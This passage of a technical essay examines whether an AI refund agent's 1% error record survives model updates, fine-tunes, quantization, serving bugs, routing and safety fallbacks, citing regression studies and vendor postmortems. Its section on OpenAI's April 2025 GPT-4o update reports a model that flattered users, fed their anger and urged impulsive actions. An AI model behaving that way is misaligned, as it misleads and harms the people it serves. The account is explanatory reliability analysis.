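| Message screening | Outside moderation service, model version unknown | **Unresolved** |
| Memory | Rule for writing notes, hash `e820…` | Checked |
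| Retrieval corpus | List of policy documents and their hashes, `37ba…` | Checked |
| Permission | Refunds up to $200 without approval | Checked |

The shop can't verify the five fields in bold, and two of them, the weights and the serving stack, affect every decision the agent makes. A later section covers other methods for testing whether the vendor serves the model it names. The memory field holds only the rule for writing notes, because the notes change with almost every task and belong in each run's record.

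Even a complete manifest only lists what a system contains. Koch warns that listing components in a bill of materials can't establish that the system meets its requirements. Gaps in the list also aren't evidence that nothing changed.

### Choosing the grain

The shop could reduce the manifest to a single hash, which would change whenever any entry did. Suppose ten entries each change about once every ten weeks, at different times. The hash would then change about once a week. If the shop handles 100 refunds a week, each configuration would have a record of about 100 refunds. Even if all 100 were correct, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the shop would need 299 correct refunds in a row, and the hash would have changed by then.

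A hand-written version number has the opposite weakness. "Refund agent 2" keeps its name until somebody decides a change is big enough for a new one, so its record could mix refunds handled under several prompts. Chan and colleagues' system identifier is similarly coarse, because they treat the system prompt as information attached to an instance. Two agents with different prompts can therefore share a system identifier.

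Two settings files with the same contents in a different order have different hashes. ACM and NovaFabric avoid some false alarms by putting data into a standard form before hashing it, which is sensible for settings that only a program reads. For text that reaches the model, the shop should hash the exact characters in their original order, since reordering or rewording could change the agent's behavior.

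The manifest can serve both needs if it keeps a hash for each entry and combines them claim by claim. For a claim that depends on the set of components S, the shop hashes only the entries in S:

h(S) = hash of the list of hᵢ for every i in S.

For the claim that no single payment above $200 goes out without approval, S contains the payment rule, the payment service and everything else that could let the agent move money. Editing the prompt doesn't change h(S), so the evidence from earlier revisions still counts if the payment company's declaration holds. For the claim that about 1% of proposed refunds are wrong, S contains the weights, the serving stack and everything that reaches the model. The shop has no hash for the weights or the serving stack, so a match on the other entries shows only that the shop's side hasn't changed.

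## New weights and fine-tunes

A change of weights is the best reason to stop relying on a reliability record. The weights affect every choice the refund agent makes, including which policy passage to apply and how much to pay. Nobody can yet read a model's new weights and list the refunds that will turn out differently, the way a programmer can often tell which functions a code edit affects. A fine-tuned model also has new weights, so the same applies to it. Running unchanged weights at lower numerical precision is a separate kind of change, which the next section covers.

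Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a strict default for banks, under which a bank would suspend an agent when a new model version appears. The bank would also discard the baseline it used to monitor the agent's reasoning. The agent would return to work only after passing validation again, and agents in Tiers 1 and 2 of their risk scale couldn't get a waiver.

It makes sense to discard the old evidence for the claim that about 1% of proposed refunds are wrong, but the rest of the rule is too strict for the shop. Read literally, it suspends an agent when a new version comes out, even if the agent is still running a pinned snapshot. It also stops all work, although the shop could go back to having an employee approve each refund. The shop also doesn't need to retest the $200 payment rule.

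### Regressions hidden by a better average

A *negative flip* is a task that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the old model passes 80 of 100 test tasks, and the new model passes four that the old one failed but fails three that the old one passed. The score rises to 81, but the new model fails three tasks that people had reason to trust the old model to do.

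Researchers report those three flips in different ways:

- As a share of all tasks, the rate is 3/100, or 3%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a computer-vision paper, uses this definition.
- As a share of the tasks the old model got right, it is 3/80, or 3.75%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use this one.
- As a share of the new model's errors, it is 3/19, or about 16%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls this the "negative flip impact".

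The second rate suits a reliability record best, because the old successes are what earned the agent its autonomy.

New weights can lower an agent's average error rate and still cause more harm. Suppose all ten of the shop's errors were on gift-card orders, and the shop now has an employee check every gift-card order. The new weights handle gift cards perfectly but get eight foreign refunds wrong in the next 1,000 refunds. The agent's error rate falls from 1.0% to 0.8%, but the number of wrong refunds that nobody checks rises from zero to eight.

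Going back to the old model causes flips too. In the 100-task example, it recovers three tasks and loses four. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested six model families on judging search results and found that undoing a successful upgrade could cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade had. For nearly all the families, a prompt with a detailed rubric led to far more regressions than a simpler one.

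### Flip rates between versions

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in language models after even the slightest changes in training. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported negative flip rates above 60% in some updates, with more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

Sheng and Lu measured five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On grade-school math, the new versions failed between 2.6% and 23.6% of the problems that the old ones had solved. On one set of programming tasks, the range was 10.1% to 14.0%. The worst case was on harder math, where Mistral's v0.3 failed 55.2% of the problems that v0.2 had solved, even though its score was 1.8 points higher.

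Some of these flips are probably weak evidence about the update's effects. On multiple-choice questions, a weak model gets some answers right by guessing, and its successor may guess differently. Sheng and Lu also ran each model only once per item, so they couldn't measure how often a small change in the odds of a correct answer flipped the result.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of Llama and Qwen the same 2,000 questions ten times. From Llama 3 to 3.1, 11.0% of questions became reliably easier for the model and 10.3% reliably harder. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%. The evidence for the losses is weak. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, he could get as many losses as he had found for Qwen. His counts for Llama are inconsistent, since 10.3% of 2,000 is 206 questions but his chance test uses 270.

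The best measurements come from Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correction for testing many questions. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, reliable changes almost never appeared by chance. The table shows the results for the two consecutive updates, excluding questions with inconclusive results.

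| Update | Test | Average change (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Practically equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad math | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% |
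| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad math | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% |

They also compared 5.4 directly with Sol. In every comparison where the average rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of questions became reliably worse.

These rates don't transfer directly to refunds. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so an agent that handles easy requests would probably show fewer changes. But their threshold is far too loose for the shop. If the old model got a question wrong once in 50 runs and the new one got it wrong four times, they would count the two results as practically equivalent.

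Part of the decline was in formatting. On the instruction test, Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when surface formatting errors were not penalized. A person reading the replies might not notice a decline, but a program that needs an exact format would fail more often. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar problems across Claude versions in a small manual check. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested metadata.

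The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and reported that accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique apparently written about an earlier version of the paper, objected that all 500 test numbers were prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so neither was really checking. Formatting was also an issue, because the study marked generated code as a failure if extra text stopped it from running directly, without testing whether the code itself was correct.

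Critics of the study concluded that it showed a change in GPT-4's behavior but not a loss of capability. They accepted that either could break an application. A reliability record describes behavior, so the team running the agent has the same problem whether the new model can't do a task or just no longer does it with the old prompt.

An agent test suggests that a single update can reduce reliability more than these question sets indicate. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 33 tasks in which they had to reuse something a tool had returned, such as a signed link or a login token, without altering it or letting it expire. GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7% of 99 attempts, GPT-5.1 in 48.5% and GPT-5.2 in 74.8%. GPT-5.1's additional failures mostly involved altered or missing data. A shop whose refund tool requires an exact order token could have had a good record with GPT-5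 and then had more refunds fail after updating to GPT-5.1.

An overall score can also hide a decline in one kind of behavior. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 on 26 emotional-support scenarios. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on holding back unwanted advice, while no other measure fell by more than 0.77 points and several rose.

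### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in detail how one such change got through its tests. It launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates over the following year, all under the same product name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update involved new *post-training*, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, which shapes how it responds. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes its own responses, which are scored using several reward signals, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

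For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

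Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

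OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had therefore talked to two sets of weights, one of them with two different system prompts, all under the name GPT-4o.

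Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither measures how sycophantic the model became. They also concern ChatGPT, not the endpoints that businesses rent. A similar update to a refund agent's model could still make the agent give in to customers who demand refunds they aren't owed. If few customers in the shop's log argued with the agent, replaying their requests could miss the problem, as OpenAI's tests did.

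### Fine-tunes, adapters and continual learning

A team can also cause this kind of change by fine-tuning its model. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) followed an agent that operates websites through several rounds of further training, testing each version three times on 150 ordinary tasks. Every update in the first stage improved 23 to 28 tasks and made 19 to 21 worse. After the last update, 48 failed attempts became successes and 33 successes became failures, for a net gain of 15. With three attempts per task, some of these changes are probably random variation between runs, but a team that looked only at the total would have missed all the losses.

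An agent's careful habits may be especially easy to lose. Wang and colleagues found that no model scored meaningfully above zero on their tasks before post-training, while the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 reached 56.6% after it. They infer that post-training teaches an agent to wait before retrying, copy data exactly and refuse forbidden actions, and that more post-training can erode these habits. They compared released models and did not run a controlled fine-tuning experiment, but the shop still has reason to be careful about training on its own log. All 1,000 entries are refunds, so the agent would see no examples of a justified refusal and could learn that every request ends in payment.

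Many developers fine-tune with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they train while the original weights stay fixed. The hash of the original weights stays the same even though the agent has changed, so the manifest needs a separate entry for each adapter. *MUSCLE* uses an adapter to make a new model more compatible with its predecessor, and Cacioli reports that it cut negative flips by up to 40%. An adapter can apparently change many answers despite its small size, and the same method could introduce flips as well as remove them. If the shop tests two adapters separately and then loads both, it should test the combination, because OpenAI's changes also looked harmless one at a time.

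In *continual learning*, the agent keeps training on new tasks while it works, so its weights may change every week or even every night. A log pooled over ten weekly versions shows their average reliability, which may differ from that of the eleventh. Researchers don't yet agree on a shortcut for predicting what such training will make a model forget. Sheng and Lu report that one group found that the shift in the model's output probabilities was a strong and consistent predictor, while another found its value limited and inconsistent. The simplest remedy is to freeze the weights between scheduled releases and test each release. Methods that can detect even a single fine-tuning step, which a later section covers, would help confirm that the weights are frozen.

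### How much carries over

Successive versions still have a lot in common. In Xu and Wu's comparisons, 54% to 80% of questions were practically equivalent, and Cacioli found no reliable change on 79% of questions for Llama and 72% for Qwen. Some tendencies also move steadily in one direction. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measured how often models reach an answer through an illegitimate shortcut, and found that the rate fell with each GPT and Gemini version it tested. In the Claude Opus line, the rate fell through version 4.7 but rose in 4.8, which also scored lower, so extrapolating from the earlier versions would have given the wrong prediction for 4.8.

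Shared initial training doesn't by itself justify carrying over an error rate from one model to another. Wang and colleagues say that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have the same initial training, yet success on the researchers' tasks fell by 22 points between the two. The 2023 critics give a reason to expect more continuity: initial training is so expensive that companies don't repeat it for an existing model, so the capabilities it produced should largely persist through later fine-tuning.

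The shop could keep part of its record if it knew which tasks would flip. Sheng and Lu tested whether negative flips were concentrated among answers the old model had given with low confidence. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than random, and a score below 0.5 means the flips tended to be among the more confident answers. The scores were 0.74 to 0.84 on one multiple-choice test but only 0.44 to 0.64 on one set of programming tasks. They also sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, choosing them by how much the two versions differed. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three cases they tried.

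Even a small flip rate matters to an agent that is right 99% of the time. The lowest rate Sheng and Lu measured across the five updates was 2.6%. At that rate, about 26 of the shop's 990 correct refunds would become errors. Even if the new model fixed all ten old errors, its error rate would be 2.6%, more than double the 1% on which the shop based its $200 permission. Routine refunds may well be more stable than the math problems behind that figure, but the shop can only find out by testing the new weights. The 1,000 logged requests are useful for that test because the shop already knows how each one should have ended.

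## Quantization and serving software

Changes to the serving stack can alter an agent's behavior even if nobody retrains its model. The stack determines how precisely the weights are stored, the order of the arithmetic and how each token is chosen. A company that runs its own model might change these settings to fit the model on a cheaper graphics card, and a provider can change them without renaming the model.

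### How quantization changes a choice

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. *Quantization* means storing the weights or computing with them at lower precision, often 8 or 4 bits, to save memory and time. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so a typical method splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. For example, one group might contain the four weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.70.

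1. Divide the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by 7. The scale is 0.70/7 = 0.1.
2. Divide every weight by the scale, which gives 3.1, −1.2, 0.7 and −7.
3. Round to whole numbers and store them: 3, −1, 1 and −7.
4. When the model runs, multiply by the scale again. The weights are now 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.7.

The rounding error is at most half the scale, or 0.05. With 8 bits, the scale would be 0.70/127 and the largest possible error about 18 times smaller. More refined methods use sample text to choose scales and rounding that do less harm.

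These errors carry through the calculation and shift the model's logits, the final scores it gives to every possible next token. At temperature zero, the software picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the refund agent's model scores "refund" at 5.2 and "escalate" at 5.1. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the agent escalates the request instead of paying the refund. The same shift would not change the agent's choice if the scores were 9.0 and 5.1.

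Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, describe this with the margin m, the score of the correct token minus the score of its strongest rival. Quantization adds a random shift η to the margin, and the chance of a wrong choice changes by

Δp(m) = average over η of σ(−(m + η)/τ) − σ(−m/τ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and τ sets how sharply the choice depends on the margin. The change is close to zero when the margin is large. Jang and colleagues place its maximum near m = 0, which is slightly off. If upward and downward shifts are equally likely, Δp is exactly zero at a tie and peaks at a small positive margin, where the model was narrowly right. Where the model was narrowly wrong, quantization makes the right choice more likely. Quantization should therefore fix some errors while it causes others.

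### A flat score and twice the failed calls

Jang and colleagues tested quantized agents on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used. They ran 114 telecom tasks four times at each precision. When they replaced the 16-bit weights of Google's Gemma-4-31B with 4-bit ones, its success rate fell from 66.7% to 65.4%. This drop is within the noise, since repeating a run had moved a score by about 1.5 points. But the share of tool calls that named a tool outside the agent's list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

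Of the 24 wrongly called tools, 23 existed but belonged to the simulated customer, who can also act in the telecom tasks, for example by switching off airplane mode. The 16-bit agent made the same mistake, but less often. Only three of the 4-bit agent's 1,646 such calls named a tool that the 16-bit agent had never wrongly called.

The success rate doesn't fully reflect this because the benchmark checks only how an episode ends and allows ten failed calls before it stops the agent. Failed calls rose from 1.45 to 3.64 per episode, usually still well below the limit, and both versions recovered from failures 55% of the time. When Jang and colleagues rescored the same logs with a limit of five failed calls, the 4-bit agent was 7.5 points behind the 16-bit one. With a limit of two, it was 16.7 points behind. Some of the added failures also occurred in episodes that the agent would have lost anyway.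 The number of episodes that reached the ten-call limit rose from 5 to 46, far more than the drop in the score.

The recount is a projection from old logs, so a new run with a tighter limit would be a better test. The telecom results also show that the amplification was far from universal.

| Model | Success, 16-bit | Success, 4-bit | Calls outside tool list, 16-bit | Same, 4-bit | Significant rise in such calls? |
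|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% | Yes |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% | No |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.38% | 0.47% | No |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.26% | No |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.26% | 1.21% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.61% | 0.43% | No |

None of the changes in success was significant. In the retail tasks, which are closer to the shop's work, the rate of wrong order and customer numbers also did not change significantly for any of the four models tested. At 8 bits, no score fell significantly and no telecom error rate changed. One Gemma model's retail errors rose by 1.4 points at 8 bits, but the 95% interval, from −0.2 to 3.0, includes zero.

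Jang and colleagues suggest measuring a model's error rate at 16 bits before quantizing it, since quantization has little to amplify if the model almost never makes a certain mistake. But a low rate is only mildly reassuring. Qwen-3.5-27B started with a lower error rate than Qwen-3.6-27B, and its rate still rose by 0.95 percentage points after quantization. An increase of that size would nearly double the shop's 1% error rate.

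The agent can retry after calling the wrong tool, but not after sending a refund to the wrong person, so the shop has much less room for error than the benchmark. If the shop moves to 4-bit weights, it should count failed and corrected calls as well as final refunds.

### Results that depend on the test

Retries kept the telecom scores flat, so it matters whether quantization weakens an agent's ability to recover. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The twenty tasks involved managing orders, such as applying a customer's discount. Hu made one tool call fail temporarily in each run and wrote five prompts with different instructions about when to retry.

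On tasks that both versions could complete when there were no faults, 8-bit Qwen's recovery rate was 50 percentage points lower than 4-bit Qwen's under one prompt and 35 points higher under another. The intervals for both differences excluded zero. The 8-bit Llama's recovery rate was 0 to 20.2 points higher than the 4-bit version's, and only the largest difference was clearly above zero.

Under one prompt, Hu could get three different answers from the same Llama runs:

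- If he scored each version on the tasks that it could do without faults, the 4-bit version was 17.5 points ahead. But it could do only 10 of the tasks, and the 8-bit version could do 19.
- On the nine tasks that both could do, there was no difference.
- Over all twenty tasks, with a failure for any task that a version couldn't do without faults, the 8-bit version was 28.3 points ahead.

Strict formatting rules reversed that last result. When Hu applied them, the 8-bit version's 28.3-point lead became a 15-point deficit, because it often submitted a sum such as `200.0 * 0.5` where the prompt asked for an amount. The shop should mark answers the way its own payment tool would, since a customer gets no refund if the tool rejects a correct sum. Hu's study covered only twenty tasks and two old models, so it can't establish which precision the shop should choose, but it is good evidence against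 relying on someone else's result.

Going back to full precision doesn't reliably help either. In *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran small Qwen3 agents with simulated 4-bit weights until the 16-bit model would have used a tool differently. They then substituted the 16-bit model's action and let the 4-bit agent continue. This changed the outcome of 15.5% to 20.9% of runs, but it caused about as many failures as it prevented. On 34 new telecom tasks, it caused more failures than it prevented. The 16-bit model helped more when quantization was harsher. When it chose the action and also completed the rest of the task, success clearly improved in two of five such settings, by 12.4 and 18.4 points.

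Lyu and colleagues also made a second 4-bit version of the same model, using different samples from the same calibration data. Substituting this version's actions changed about as many outcomes as substituting the 16-bit model's actions. Because two 4-bit files made from one model can produce different actions, "4-bit" is too vague for a configuration manifest, which needs a hash of the quantized file.

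Quantizing a model to very low precision does obvious damage. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three Polish-language models on 67 tool-use tasks at six precisions. Between 3 and 2 bits, their success rates fell from 71.6% to 4.5%, from 46.3% to 14.9% and from 22.4% to 1.5%. The largest model mostly made up an answer at the first step, while a smaller model derived from it kept working for thousands of tokens before failing. In an earlier version of the test, the collapse seemed to come between 4 and 3 bits because the scoring penalized models that had correctly rounded an intermediate result.

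### Why identical requests get different answers

Prejzner's tasks included pairs with identical prompts and settings. Even at temperature zero, the model's raw output matched in only 100 of 180 pairs.

Computers round after every floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects the common explanation that a model's outputs vary because a graphics card's many cores can finish in an unpredictable order. A graphics card that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

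The variation comes mainly from other people's requests, which the server handles together with the shop's in a *batch*. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the shop can't see. The server's *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. In a small batch, a kernel may divide one long sum among several cores and then add the partial results, while in a large batch it may give each core a whole sum. So the same refund request can get slightly different logits at noon and at midnight, and a different action if two tokens are nearly tied.

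Thinking Machines proposes *batch-invariant* kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires rewriting the normalization, matrix multiplication and attention operations. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the new kernels produced the same completion every time but increased a job's running time from 26 seconds to 42.

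Later measurements showed larger slowdowns. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels more than doubled response time, whereas keeping the batch shape fixed added only 5.4% to 6.9%. *Detent* (2026) reports that a fixed order inside each kernel isn't always enough for deterministic output, because the serving software's choice of kernel also depends on the batch.

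Caching causes variation even when a server handles one request at a time. An agent resends its whole conversation at every step, so servers usually store their calculations for the repeated part and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature zero. With reuse off, repeated runs produced identical tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B on one popular serving program, turning reuse on changed the agent's trajectory in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Most of that increase seems to come from the kernels, the low-level code that runs the calculations, used for 4-bit weights. When the same rounded values ran through the 16-bit kernels, the rate was not detectably different from the rate with 16-bit weights.

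On grade-school math problems, reuse turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. The cache of stored calculations can also be quantized, but the effect is unclear. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), one of the four agents made 1.8 tool calls per task with a quantized cache and 3.1 with an unquantized one, but the effect wasn't statistically significant across all four.

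Hardware changes can have similar effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses differed significantly when the number or version of graphics cards changed. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Serving software can also have bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic was serving Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and each kind needed its own optimizations.

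On August 5, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming one-million-token context window. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Routing was also "sticky", so someone who had reached a wrong server was likely to return to it. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and says the rollout ended on September 18.

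Misrouting 0.8% of requests can affect a much larger share of tasks, because an agent calls its model repeatedly. If a refund takes ten calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 8% of refunds will include a misrouted call. Sticky routing, which keeps sending later calls to the same server, concentrates the misrouted calls in fewer refunds.

On August 25, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on the servers that use Google's chips. These servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai word, or code could contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic undid the change. Anthropic does not report what share of traffic was affected by this bug or by the one in its token-selection code.

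The token-selection bug had a longer history. Some steps of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out entirely. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Haiku 3.5 and undid the change for that model on September 4. It also undid the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after complaints consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

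Users had been complaining since early August. Before each deployment, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, spot-checked the change and tried it on a small group. These checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, much as the telecom agent's retries kept its score flat. The evaluations were also noisy. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, and the bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them to a load-balancing change that looked routine.

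Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and moved some operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating users' reports.

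This account is Anthropic's own and doesn't quantify how much worse the affected answers were. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A customer's manifest would have shown no change, because the model names and weights stayed the same throughout.

### Which serving changes are harmless

The shop needs its agent to keep the same error rate but can tolerate different wording. Ordinary swings in server load don't invalidate the record, because the 1,000 refunds ran at whatever batch sizes the server was using, and the 1% error rate includes any mistakes that resulted. This doesn't hold if the record comes from a quiet test server and the agent then moves to a busy one.

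For any other change, an exact match is the best evidence that the reliability record still applies. Someone who controls the server can run the same requests before and after the change and compare every token and its probability. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports such a check for a move to another machine with a different graphics driver. All 80 tasks matched, with and without reuse of earlier calculations. The test should cover the batch sizes and cache settings used in production, since a bug like Anthropic's may appear only with some of them.

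If the outputs differ, the shop has to show that its error rate is still acceptable, and published studies are too imprecise to show this. The equivalence tests of Jang and colleagues treated changes of up to 7.5 points in either direction as equivalent, while the shop's error rate is only 1%.

| Serving change | Does the 1% error rate still stand? |
|---|---|
| Usual variation in load | Yes, if the record came from similar load |
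| New machine, driver or software version with exactly matching outputs | Yes, for the settings tested |
| Cache reuse turned on or off | Retest; studies found many changed runs but no net loss of accuracy |
| 16-bit to 8-bit weights | Retest; large losses look unlikely |
| Different type or number of graphics cards | Retest unless outputs match |
| Any move to 4-bit weights, or a new 4-bit file | No; retest and count failed tool calls |
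| 3-bit weights or lower | No; treat as a new model |
| New routing or token-selection code | No, until tests on the live system pass |

A team that uses a hosted model usually can't run the exact-match test, because the provider controls batching and caching. Two providers hosting the same open weights may also run them differently.

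## Routing, fallbacks and third-party hosts

An application can request one model and receive an answer from another. A *router* picks a model for each request, often to save money. A safety *fallback* sends a request to a different model after a safety check blocks the first model. If a model has open weights, which anyone can download, the application may get the right model, but the company running it can vary. In each case, the agent that handles the shop's refunds can change while the shop's prompt and settings file stay the same.

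### Routers

A typical router estimates how hard each request is and sends easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. The shop might use a small model for a cracked kettle and a large one for an order paid partly with gift cards. Its 1% error rate would then depend on both models and the routing rule. Changing the rule so that more refunds count as easy can change the error rate even if both models stay the same, so the router needs its own entry in the manifest.

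Choosing a model may still leave open which company will run it. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, tested a router that chose between an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model. They counted a host as acceptable if its accuracy was within 5 points of the best host's. Always using the cheapest host sent 55.9% of general-knowledge questions and 57.5% of programming tasks to unacceptable hosts. Choosing hosts by measured accuracy reduced both figures to zero, but raised costs by 2.6% for the general-knowledge questions and 18.9% for the programming tasks. For grade-school math, the cheapest host was already acceptable.

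### Anthropic's fallback from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic runs safety classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four triggers: offensive cybersecurity, a large share of biology questions with both harmful and harmless uses, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a few tasks involved in building frontier language models. The classifiers are intentionally broad, so they also block some harmless requests.

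Anthropic's own apps rerun a blocked request on an Opus model by default. They show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back.

A business that rents the model has to opt in. Otherwise, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, a blocked request comes back as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", which monitoring based on error codes won't notice. If the business has opted in, the response reports the switch in three places:

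- The `model` field names the model that produced the answer.
- A `fallback` block marks each handoff and gives the category of the refusal, if there is one.
- The `usage.iterations` list records every attempt, including refused ones.

After a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Those requests carry no `fallback` block because no model refused them, so counting blocks will undercount the switches. This "sticky" routing is not guaranteed, so Fable could take over again in the middle of a task.

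A customer can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. If a customer returning weedkiller attaches a toxicology report, the refund agent might finish the task on another model. If the agent saved part of that report to memory, the note could trigger another fallback on the customer's next claim.

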